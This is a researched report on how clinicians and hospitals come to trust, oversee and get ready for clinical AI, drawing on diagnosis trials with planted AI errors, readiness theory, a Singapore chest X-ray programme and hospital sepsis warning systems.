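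Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, versus 90.5% in the other group. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients for whom both had sound advice, their reasoning scores differed by about 28 points on the other three. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of the physicians consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

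The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead doctors even after 20 hours of AI training. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians, has the same limitation, because everyone had the training before the researchers divided them into groups.

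Some of the 14-point difference may come from the loss of good advice, so Qazi and colleagues go too far in attributing all of it to automation bias. A physician who spotted all three errors would still have had to diagnose those patients without help, while the comparison group had sound recommendations to consult. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

General knowledge of AI is a limited defence against its errors. A nurse who learns only that alert software makes mistakes can do little except trust every alert somewhat less. To doubt only the alerts that are likely to be wrong, the nurse needs to know the particular errors that this software makes. The natural way to teach those errors is to have people practise on a mix of right outputs and known wrong ones, and to give them feedback. A trial of this method would compare people trained this way with people who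 took an ordinary course.

Two studies from 2026 come close to making that comparison. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then a practice case with a chatbot. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after consulting it. Accuracy improved for 65 students, mostly those who had started out weakest, and worsened for 26. Students whose accuracy stayed the same rated the chatbot as less influential than the other two groups did. Those whose accuracy changed evidently noticed that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. All the students heard the lecture, so its own effect is unknown.

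Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, provided information about likely errors in each case. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

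The cues directed the physicians' doubts to particular cases, as knowledge of the system's errors would have done. They may work less well outside the trial. Other models are unlikely to share an error that a researcher inserted by hand, but models trained on similar material to ChatGPT may share its own mistakes, and the light will then be green even though the answer is wrong.

### Skill at the task itself

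Task skill has clearer effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
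|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestions were correct, the three groups did almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. A hospital that observed the groups only when the suggestions were correct would miss this difference and conclude that it could replace its senior radiologists with junior ones. The software was simulated, and 30% of its last 40 suggestions were wrong, so the exact percentages would not carry over to a real clinic.

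Zewe reports similar evidence on skin disease in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. In that research, non-experts deferred to a language model even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught its errors.

However, experts can resist bad advice just because they resist most advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions with AI support. On average, they switched to the AI's right answer in only 10% of the cases where they should have, and kept their own right answer in 86% of the cases where the AI was wrong. These rates sum to 96%, and switching at random would give 100%, so the dermatologists avoided wrong advice because they rarely followed any advice. Those with more medical experience relied on the AI less.

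A second reader might catch what the first one misses. If two very experienced radiologists each had a 45.5% chance of rating a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would be right 70% of the time. For two inexperienced radiologists, the figure would be 36%. But both readers would have seen the same misleading suggestion, so their mistakes would probably coincide more often than independent mistakes would. A second reader who rated the mammogram before seeing the suggestion would be more useful. The pair would still have to settle any disagreement, and this kind of cross-checking is a separate skill. The experiments with cadets, physicians and radiologists scored individuals, so they did not measure how well teams cross-check.

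Task skill also needs practice. A radiologist who mostly confirms suggestions spends less time reading scans unaided, and may slowly lose the skill needed to catch the software's errors. Because results recorded with the software on do not show this loss, detecting it requires measuring the same doctors without AI before and after they start using it, while allowing for changes in their patients and workload.

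### Putting a number on a team

In *trustSense*, Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues (2025) try to measure the competence of whole teams with an online questionnaire that scores what they call a team's maturity. It has separate versions for the engineers who build a system, the professionals who use it and the security staff who defend it, and a fourth that lets investigators profile attackers. The three team versions assess technical proficiency and twelve traits, including responsibility, resilience, problem-solving, motivation and knowledge sharing. For professional users, technical proficiency means interpreting outputs critically and recognising bias.

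In a small team, the manager submits one set of answers that the members have agreed on. In a larger team, members answer anonymously and each person's browser calculates a score. The server adds the score to the team's running total and discards the individual score, so the manager sees only the average and advice suited to it. An average of 3.5 out of 5 could therefore come from a team whose members all score near 3.5 or from one with a few experts among novices.

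All the dimensions have equal weight. If technical proficiency counts as a thirteenth dimension, a team that rates itself 4.5 on each of the twelve traits and 1 on proficiency will average 4.2. Such a team would be conscientious and highly motivated but probably could not tell when the system was wrong.

Kioskli and colleagues validated the tool in several ways. Experts and practitioners reviewed the questions for clarity and relevance. Scripts then filled in the questionnaire for invented teams, and better answers produced higher scores, which confirms that the arithmetic works. None of the validation tested whether the tool can predict outcomes.

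The researchers also ran a pilot at a European healthcare provider with an AI diagnostic tool. The engineers rated themselves 3.9 on average and the security team 3.5, and management chose workshops to address the weak points. Three months later, the teams rated themselves 0.3 to 0.4 points higher in those areas. However, people who have just attended a workshop on resilience may well rate themselves as more resilient whether or not they are. The pilot also did not include the clinicians who used the tool's diagnoses and would have had to catch its mistakes.

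The *AI_TAF* (2025) framework includes team maturity in a wider risk assessment, along with how critical the system is and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. The idea is sound, since the same software is more dangerous when the team using it cannot check it. But a maturity score with no proven link to errors could make a risky deployment look safe.

A hospital would learn more from giving a team simulated cases with planted AI errors and counting how many it caught. The result would still be a rough estimate, because a team that caught 12 of 20 errors could have a true detection rate anywhere between about 36% and 81%.

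### When the system is better than its overseer

An experienced radiologist can catch an AI's wrong suggestion by reading the mammogram. This check stops working when the system is much better at the task than the person overseeing it. In October 2026, Microsoft presented new results for one such system, MAI-DxO, which starts from a patient's initial complaint, asks questions, orders tests and arrives at a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

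The physicians worked alone, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that cases this hard usually go to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft did not test. The patients were also written simulations. Still, many hospitals would have a generalist oversee such a system, and that generalist would be wrong on most of the hard cases.

A doctor in that position might hope to add something by stepping in only when the AI looks wrong. Suppose the AI is right in 83 of 100 hard cases and the doctor in 36, and that their successes are independent. Both will be right in about 30 cases, only the AI in 53, only the doctor in 6 and neither in 11. Now suppose the doctor is an excellent judge of advice, who holds firm in five of the six cases where only the doctor is right and accepts the AI's answer in 90% of the 53 where only the AI is. The final answer will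 then be right in

30 + 53 × 0.90 + 6 × 5/6 ≈ 83 cases,

which is what the AI would have achieved alone. The doctor's two rates sum to 173%, better than any of the invented users in the earlier example, and the oversight still adds nothing to accuracy. The doctor rescues five cases and spoils about five others. To come out ahead, the doctor would have to overrule fewer than one in ten of the AI's right answers.

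Real physicians have also struggled to benefit from a model that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to diagnose cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

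An overseer who cannot diagnose better than the system needs to be good at testing its answers, which can be much easier than producing them. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may still know which blood test would rule it out, and can order the test before starting a dangerous treatment. Testing an answer takes task skill, but a different kind from making the diagnosis. The doctor has to know what evidence would count against the answer and how much harm would follow if it were wrong.

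*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Overseers are therefore likely to check least when they are least able to tell whether the AI is right. Even researchers with plenty of time can find it hard to establish the correct answer. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that when clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases in the collection Microsoft used, they corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13.

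One doctor cannot easily notice that a good system has become worse. If its accuracy on hard cases fell from 83% to 75%, a doctor who saw 20 of them would expect about five errors instead of three or four, and could not distinguish that from bad luck. Over 500 cases there would be about 125 errors instead of 85, far more than chance would explain. Someone has to collect those cases, find out what was really wrong with each patient and look for the kinds of patient on whom the system fails. This takes knowledge of the system's errors, some engineering skill, and time that doctors and nurses on a busy ward do not have unless the hospital gives it to them.

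## Organisational readiness: definitions, measures and evidence

Researchers disagree about whether organisational readiness consists of practical preparations or of what an organisation's members believe. Before switching on software that produces hundreds of alerts, for example, a hospital might set aside the people, time and data needed to follow them up.

*A theory of organizational readiness for change* (Weiner, 2009) takes the second view and divides readiness into two parts. Change commitment is the members' shared resolve to carry out a change, and change efficacy is their shared belief that together they can. Members form that belief by judging whether they know what the change requires, whether they have the resources and whether the present situation allows it. Money and staff therefore influence readiness but are not part of it. A hospital with a generous budget for its alert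 software would still be unready if the nurses thought nobody had time to make it work.

Members can commit to a change because they want it, because they feel they ought to support it or because they have no choice. Weiner considers commitment based on wanting the change the strongest form. In the theory, readiness is specific to a particular change, so a hospital might be ready for electronic records but not for a new appointment system. Readiness also requires agreement among members. If a ward's nurses rate their readiness at 5 and its doctors rate theirs at 1, the average of 3 represents neither group, and the ward has no shared readiness to measure.

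*Implementing the organizational readiness for change survey*, a study of a midwifery programme in Sierra Leone, describes a 12-item questionnaire built on this theory, with seven items on commitment and five on efficacy. The items within each part are consistent with one another (reliability of 0.91 and 0.89), but researchers still need more evidence that the scores predict how a change turns out.

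Jöhnk, Weißert and Wyrtki (2020), in *Ready or Not, AI Comes*, asked what readiness for AI in particular involves. From interviews with 25 experts, they derived 18 factors in five categories, with 58 indicators that an organisation could check. In the case of the ward's alerts, the categories might look like this:

- Strategic alignment: the software addresses a problem that the hospital's leaders want to solve.
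- Resources: the hospital has paid for the computers and for staff to respond to alerts.
- Knowledge: someone understands how the software works and where it fails.
- Culture: staff are willing to change how they work and to cooperate across departments.
- Data: the vital signs that reach the software are complete and accurate.

This list mixes beliefs with things an outsider could inspect. It records what experts consider important, and Jöhnk and colleagues did not test whether organisations that score well on it do better with AI.

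The two accounts are compatible if the beliefs Weiner describes are judgments about the assets Jöhnk and colleagues list. Readiness in Weiner's sense can then be higher or lower than real capability, much as trust can be higher or lower than trustworthiness warrants. Weiner accepts that members may overestimate what they can do together, and Jöhnk and colleagues warn that organisations' self-assessments are often biased. The bias is probably worse where psychological safety is low, because people who fear punishment for expressing doubts are unlikely to express them in a survey.

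### Willingness, adoption and audited capability

Organisational readiness is different from an individual's willingness to use AI. A nurse may be eager to use AI alerts but think that the hospital has made no arrangements for checking them. Some questionnaires use "readiness" for an individual's own skills and attitudes, so two surveys of AI readiness can measure different things.

Adoption is the decision to use a technology, and an organisation can make that decision without being ready. Ali, Prikshat and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI adoption in healthcare organisations*, interviewed 29 experts in several countries involved in bringing AI into healthcare. They describe how some hospitals buy systems that meet technical or regulatory standards but that clinicians hardly use, while in others clinicians want a tool that the hospital or the regulations do not allow. They conclude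 that readiness does not drive adoption by itself, because its effect depends on the technology and on who bears the legal risk. However, few of the experts were front-line staff.

Audited capability is what an independent inspector can confirm. *How hospital accreditation requirements bridge enablers for AI readiness* (Bellei, Debon and colleagues, 2026) compares Brazil's hospital accreditation manual with a review of what helps and hinders AI in hospitals. The manual requires hospitals to have a risk management plan, maintain their information systems and train their staff, all of which would help with AI. Bellei and colleagues say that accreditation does not guarantee success with AI, and they do not compare accredited and unaccredited hospitals. An inspector could confirm that a hospital has a risk committee without learning whether the committee has discussed the alert software.

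### How the comparison changes the answer

*Ready for What?* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2026) found that whether people think their organisations less ready for more complicated projects depends on how one makes the comparison. The study recruited 982 people online and asked them to rate up to 17 challenges for AI and robotics, from medical diagnosis to robot chefs. They scored each challenge from 1 to 5 on its significance, its complexity and the community's readiness to deal with it, which gave 15,200 sets of ratings.

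Suppose a nurse and an engineer each rate the same three challenges.

| Person | Complexity ratings | Readiness ratings | Average complexity | Average readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Engineer | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 3 |

The engineer and the nurse each think the community is less ready for the challenges they find more complex. This is a within-person comparison, which sets each rating against the same person's other ratings. The pattern doesn't appear in a between-person comparison, which uses only each person's average. On average, the engineer sees much more complexity than the nurse but reports the same readiness. Perhaps the engineer rates everything as more complex, so that the engineer's 4 means about the same as the nurse's 2.

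The real data show a weaker version of this pattern. When people rated a challenge one point more complex than they usually did, they rated readiness about 0.21 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.24). When a person's average complexity rating was one point higher than other people's, that person rated readiness only 0.05 points lower (interval 0.15 lower to 0.04 higher). This second difference could easily be due to chance. Its interval includes a small effect, but not one as large as 0.21.

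The figure of 0.21 also applies only to comparisons between challenges that a person considers equally significant. Without that condition, the pattern can reverse. Participants rated AI diagnostics as more complex than robot spa therapists (4.21 against 3.27), but they also rated readiness for AI diagnostics higher (3.28 against 2.36), perhaps because important problems attract more effort. By a rough calculation from the published averages for the 17 challenges, complexity and readiness have a correlation of only about 0.1, so the averages alone would suggest that complexity hardly matters.

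A hospital could make the same mistake by asking each ward for one overall "AI readiness" score and comparing the wards. It would do better to ask the same people about several specific projects, such as the alerts, a scheduling tool and a program that drafts discharge letters. Among the 864 participants who rated all 17 challenges, the median gap between a person's highest and lowest readiness ratings was three points on the five-point scale. This supports Weiner's claim that readiness is specific to a particular change.

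The survey is more useful as a lesson in method than as a measure of any organisation. Wang and colleagues did not define "community", only about a tenth of the participants worked in healthcare, and most judged problems outside their own jobs. The effect of 0.21 is also modest, since moving from one end of the complexity scale to the other would lower readiness by about 0.8 points.

### What a chest X-ray programme did to earn trust

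An organisation preparing to use an AI system could affect trust in it by testing it on the organisation's own patients, fitting it into the working day, training staff, saying who is responsible for errors and putting its reputation behind the system. A clinic in Singapore did most of these things when, in January 2025, it introduced software to sort chest X-rays. For *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of the clinic's doctors, ten individually and ten in two groups.

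Radiologists had been reading every X-ray, usually within about an hour. Under the new programme, the AI classifies each one as normal or abnormal. The doctor can act on a normal result immediately, and a radiologist's report follows by the next day. Abnormal X-rays go to a radiologist the same day. Doctors can override either route.

The clinic had validated the software locally and lowered its threshold for calling an X-ray abnormal, to miss fewer problems. At the new setting, the software caught 93.2% of abnormal X-rays and correctly cleared 71.7% of normal ones. Staff heard about its performance at a briefing. One doctor found the high sensitivity reassuring, because it meant an X-ray the AI called normal probably was normal.

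That inference also depends on how many of the X-rays are abnormal. In the validation, 91.3% of the software's normal results were correct, and the published figures imply that about half of the X-rays were abnormal. If only one in five had been abnormal, about 98% of the software's normal results would have been correct.

In ten weeks of use, the AI flagged 410 of 587 X-rays (70%) as abnormal. If its error rates were the same as in the validation, about 64% of the X-rays really were abnormal, and only about 86% of its normal results were correct. Or it may have been flagging more healthy patients than before, which would fit the doctors' complaint that it "overcalled". The clinic cannot tell which from a single local validation before launch. It could find out by comparing the AI's results with the radiologists' reports, but Kuang and colleagues did not measure clinical outcomes.

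How well the tool suited the doctors' work influenced whether they tried it. One doctor who had waited two or three hours for reports on busy days welcomed it. Another thought an hour and a half was an acceptable wait and asked why anything had to change. A third saw more than 40 patients a day but ordered only about two chest X-rays, so faster results made little difference. Doctors who see no use for a tool will not get the experience they need to judge it, so their trust or distrust will continue to depend on what others tell them.

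Training had a limited role here, because a briefing on the software's accuracy could not give less confident doctors the skill to check its results. These doctors tended to wait for the radiologist. Doctors who were already confident at reading X-rays found the AI most useful, because they could check its result and act.

The doctors cared a great deal about who would be responsible for a mistake. They accepted the programme partly because radiologists still read every X-ray and so shared the legal risk. One said that without the radiologists, all the responsibility would fall on the family doctor, which would be unfair. Much of the doctors' apparent trust in the AI was therefore trust in an arrangement that included radiologists, and a clinic that removed the radiologists could not expect to keep that trust.

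The arrangement also has a weakness that the interviews hardly cover. When the AI wrongly calls an X-ray normal, the radiologist's report may now arrive the next day instead of after an hour. Patients whom the software has missed therefore wait longest for the check that could catch the error, unless the doctor notices something and asks for an early report.

### When an institution's backing is a good reason

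Some of the Singapore doctors trusted the software because the institution had adopted it. One said that it "seems more credible when the whole institution has put weight behind it". Many assumed that someone had validated the software rigorously and that regulators had reviewed it.

They were largely right, because Singapore's regulator had approved the software and the clinic had validated and reviewed it itself. But an institution's backing, like a colleague's praise, is evidence of quality only if the institution would have withheld it from a bad tool. A doctor who merely assumes that the clinic checked the software would be just as confident in a clinic that hadn't.

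A busy doctor can reasonably rely on a hospital that has tested a system on its own patients, has rejected or changed systems that failed, and keeps checking after launch. Few doctors could do this work themselves. But they need a way to find out whether the hospital has done it, such as a short published record of the results and of what would lead the hospital to switch the system off.

Support from senior staff can also lead doctors to use a tool without trusting it. One doctor said that in their culture, nobody asks why when senior people give an instruction. Weiner would describe this as commitment based on having no choice. The interviews may understate such reservations, since a doctor conducted them at the participants' workplace and one of the researchers had overseen the programme. They also included only doctors who had used the tool at least once.

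US surveys give some idea of how often hospitals test the AI they back. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. According to Healthcare Dive, 82% of the hospitals using it in 2024 said they had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% said they had evaluated it for bias, and 79% said they had evaluated or monitored it after introducing it.

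Hospitals reported these figures themselves, so the figures probably make them look better than they are. A hospital that reviewed a vendor's summary and one that followed up a thousand patients might both report having evaluated a model. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) acknowledges that the depth of evaluation varies. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) describes an analysis of the 2023 data that found hospitals often did not assess models on their own patients before using them.

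AI adoption and local evaluation also vary with a hospital's size and affiliation. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports adoption rates of 86% for hospitals that belong to a larger system and 37% for independent ones. It also reports that 80% of hospitals used models from the company that supplied their electronic records, which is little evidence that the models suit local patients. *Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance* found that larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals were more likely to evaluate accuracy and bias locally. A nurse at a small independent hospital using such a model therefore has less reason, on average, to treat the hospital's backing as evidence that the model is trustworthy.

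In British primary care, staff at each level seem to look to someone else for approval. For *Bridging trust gaps*, Sides, Kbaier and colleagues (2025) surveyed 133 National Health Service (NHS) employees in 2023 and interviewed nine of them. Among front-line staff, 44% said they would use AI if others did. Managers wanted evidence that AI worked, and two said it would need support from senior leaders or approval from the NHS. Yet only 4 of the 31 respondents at the policy-making level (13%) thought they could influence whether AI was introduced, compared with 42% of managers.

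If front-line staff wait for colleagues, managers wait for leaders and leaders feel they have little say, a practice may never start using a good tool. Once a tool has official approval, the same deference could lead to wide use even though nobody at the practice has tested it. The survey questions covered AI in general, without defining it, so the results show whom people say they would follow but not how they would respond to a particular tool. Several respondents wanted to know who would be held responsible for an error, and one pointed out that an AI cannot be prosecuted or lose its licence to practise.

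### Does readiness produce trust, or trust readiness?

Several researchers reverse the order described so far and treat preparation as a result of trust. Alsalloum, Badr and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners*, surveyed 182 nurses, doctors, dentists and other staff once each. In their statistical model, trust in AI leads people to accept it, and acceptance makes them ready to use it. Readiness here means an individual's knowledge, ability, vision and ethics, so the study does not measure organisational readiness in Weiner's sense.

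The associations are strong. Combined across every path in the model, the published figures imply that people whose trust was one standard deviation higher had readiness about 0.74 standard deviations higher. But the researchers chose the direction of each effect before they looked at the data, and the survey could not have shown whether those directions were wrong. Good training might lead people to trust AI, which would produce the same correlation. The model also fits the data only moderately well, and the questionnaire barely distinguished acceptance from readiness, with an overlap of 0.848 against a conventional limit of 0.85.

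Whether trust leads to readiness matters because Alsalloum and colleagues recommend building trust first and training people immediately afterwards. In their sample, 49% of respondents considered themselves well informed about AI, but 41% believed that its outputs are free of bias and only 17% correctly rejected that claim. Raising these people's trust before they learn how AI fails would make them more willing to use it but no better at noticing its errors, so training should come first even if trust does lead to readiness.

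Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026) surveyed 109 healthcare staff in Romania for *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*. They measured how well staff understood legal responsibility for AI errors, how confident they were about disclosing an error, and whether they intended to use AI. They then fitted models with the three measures in different orders, but survey data like these can show little about which order is correct.

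| Assumed order | Estimated indirect effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge → confidence → intention | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
| Confidence → knowledge → intention | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| Knowledge → intention → confidence | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.14 |

Every order gave a statistically significant result. The first estimate is the largest, but Popa and colleagues explain that the three models are statistically equivalent, so the data give no reason to prefer one of them. Someone who published only one model could have presented it as support for their theory.

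In the same survey, people who already used AI at work trusted it more than those who did not (3.5 against 3.1 on a five-point scale). Using it may have increased their trust, or people who trusted it may have been more likely to start. Some people who lost trust may also have stopped using it, which would raise the average among current users.

In the data collected by Wang and colleagues, when people trusted the technology for a particular challenge one point more than was usual for them, they also rated readiness about 0.15 points higher. Some people give high ratings to everything, which alone would make trust and readiness rise together in an ordinary survey, but it cannot explain this result because each person is compared only with themselves. The comparison does not show which came first, because people gave both ratings at the same time.

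Weiner's theory suggests that the two parts of readiness, commitment to a change and belief in the organisation's ability to make it, may be related to trust in different ways, which a single readiness score would not show. Trust probably contributes to commitment, because people commit to a change when they value it, and trusting the AI system is one reason to value it. Belief in the organisation's ability depends more on staff, time and training. When a hospital provides these, people may trust the system more because they expect someone to catch its mistakes.

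Readiness and trust may also influence each other over time. For *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, Übellacker (2025) interviewed seven experts on AI implementation, who described a cycle. They said that people who encountered AI's limits while using it developed more realistic expectations and often more trust, especially when colleagues helped them make sense of the experience. Organisations then turned these lessons into rules and training, which affected what people experienced next. The interviews suggest that such a cycle exists, but seven are too few to establish how common it is.

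Researchers have seldom followed the same organisations for months or years, although doing so would help. Rebecca Vining and colleagues examined 803 papers and drew on 54 for a scoping review of trustworthy AI and organisational trust, announced by the Irish research centre ADAPT (2025). They found a lack of long-term studies and too little attention to the context of each deployment and the organisation's maturity. They also argue that complying with a checklist for trustworthy AI is not enough to create trust within an organisation.

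In a stronger test, many hospitals would introduce the same software, and researchers would randomly choose which ones first received local validation, training and a named person to handle errors. They would measure trust and readiness before and after, and record how often staff followed the software's correct and incorrect advice. The test would also need to include some hospitals where the software performed badly. If preparation raised trust as much there as elsewhere, it would be making staff more confident without making their trust better calibrated.

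## Sepsis warning systems in hospitals

Hospitals' experience with sepsis warnings is a rough test of whether preparation makes an AI system more useful and users' trust in it more justified. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce the risk of death, but the early signs are easy to mistake for something else.

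A sepsis warning that comes a few hours early can save a life, but a false one takes up a clinician's time, may lead to needless antibiotics and makes the next warning easier to ignore. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, an early alert popped up more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. According to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), staff cancelled 86% of the notifications and patients did no better.

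### Sepsis Watch: nurses between the model and the doctors

In 2015, front-line clinicians at Duke proposed a replacement, and a team of doctors, nurses, statisticians and engineers spent more than two years building it. The clinicians thought most failures in treating sepsis came from missed follow-up steps, so the team designed Sepsis Watch to track treatment as well as predict the illness. The team trained its model on about 42,000 hospital stays at Duke. Every hour, the model estimates how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours, but it cannot show how it reached its estimates.

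The team did not want to exhaust the emergency doctors again, so it sent the alerts to rapid response nurses, critical-care nurses who help with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. One nurse per shift watched the patient list on a tablet and phoned the emergency physician about anyone who was at high risk or already met the criteria for sepsis. The physician decided whether to treat the patient, and the nurse then checked that each step of the treatment happened. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and about 7 were at high risk. Only 20% of high-risk warnings were correct at the threshold the team chose.

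*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the preparations for using a sepsis warning system. The software ran silently for three months, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. The nurses trained in person on a test version. A one-page sheet told staff what the model was for, where nobody had tested it and when to stop using it. The team set targets for improvement and discussed switching the software off if those targets weren't met. The preparations took about 8,000 staff hours, or roughly four people working full-time for a year, not counting the students and trainees who helped.

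Duke had the resources for the change, but not everyone was committed to it. Hospital leaders considered sepsis in the emergency department a priority, while many physicians there did not. Under Weiner's definition, which requires agreement among members, the hospital was only partly ready.

A new system disrupts working relationships, and the nurses had to mend them, which Elish and Watkins call "repair work" in *Repairing Innovation* (2020). The nurses and the emergency physicians barely knew each other, yet the nurses now had to phone the physicians about the diagnosis of patients the nurses had never seen. One nurse responded "Are you kidding me?" to the plan, according to Hao (2023) in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*.

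Head nurses held pizza parties to win over their colleagues. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight nurses and seven physicians and learned that nurses had also worked out how to make their calls welcome. They avoided calling during shift changes, discussed several patients in one call and asked whether it was a good time. Before calling, they read the patient's record so that they could answer questions, a step the designers had not planned. Elish and Watkins argue that such work is often hidden and undervalued, although the system depends on it.

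A physician who took such a call heard a colleague's summary of the case along with the model's warning, so accepting the advice did not require much trust in the model. Elish and Watkins wondered whether care improved because the calls kept sepsis on physicians' minds, according to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues about becoming more vigilant while waiting for the phone to ring. The hospital could have tested this explanation by having nurses make some calls about patients chosen by a simple rule instead of the model. Nurses sometimes waited for more test results before phoning, so physicians lost part of the early warning.

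The evidence that Sepsis Watch saved lives is weaker than its reputation suggests. Hao reports that sepsis deaths fell dramatically, based on anecdotal evidence from managers and clinicians. Sendak and colleagues published outcomes only for the period before the launch, when 51% of emergency patients with sepsis received three key measures within three hours and 8.9% died in hospital. The 2025 review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits the system with improving treatment, but the treatment rates it cites are these pre-launch figures.

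### The Epic Sepsis Model: a vendor's tool

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the stays.

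*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports that the model's area under the curve was 0.63. This means the model would score a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The US health institute NHLBI reports that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709) while raising alerts for 18% of all stays. Staff would therefore have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

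According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold for alerts, which would produce more false positives. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients that linked its system to fewer sepsis deaths. The threshold argument does little to answer the criticism. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases at the low threshold and would have missed more at a higher one, and the area under the curve does not depend on the threshold.

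The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Epic had defined it by billing codes, which one of the researchers calls imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A hospital could have discovered the problem by running the model silently for three months and comparing the scores with the hospital's own clinical definition of sepsis. At Michigan, three months would have covered about 750 cases.

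*Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and found an area under the curve of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, so Michigan was not an isolated case. Results varied greatly between sites, so a hospital could not have relied on the pooled average to predict its own results either.

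Part of the model's apparent skill may also have come from relying on the actions of clinicians who already suspected sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports a success rate of 87% that fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A model that responds to doctors' own orders can easily gain their trust because its alerts match what they already suspect, but it can also annoy them. One Duke physician complained to Sandhu and colleagues that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later.

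### TREWS: a high response rate

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, sends alerts through the electronic record. Each alert prompts the physician or other responsible clinician to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) summarises two years of data from five hospitals. The system screened 469,419 patient encounters, raised 31,591 alerts and identified 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours. Response rates for most such systems are between 6% and 45%.

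Dismissing an alert also counts as evaluating it, so the 89% shows that clinicians were willing to look at the warnings, but not that they agreed with them. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, which suggests that they did not approve the warnings automatically.

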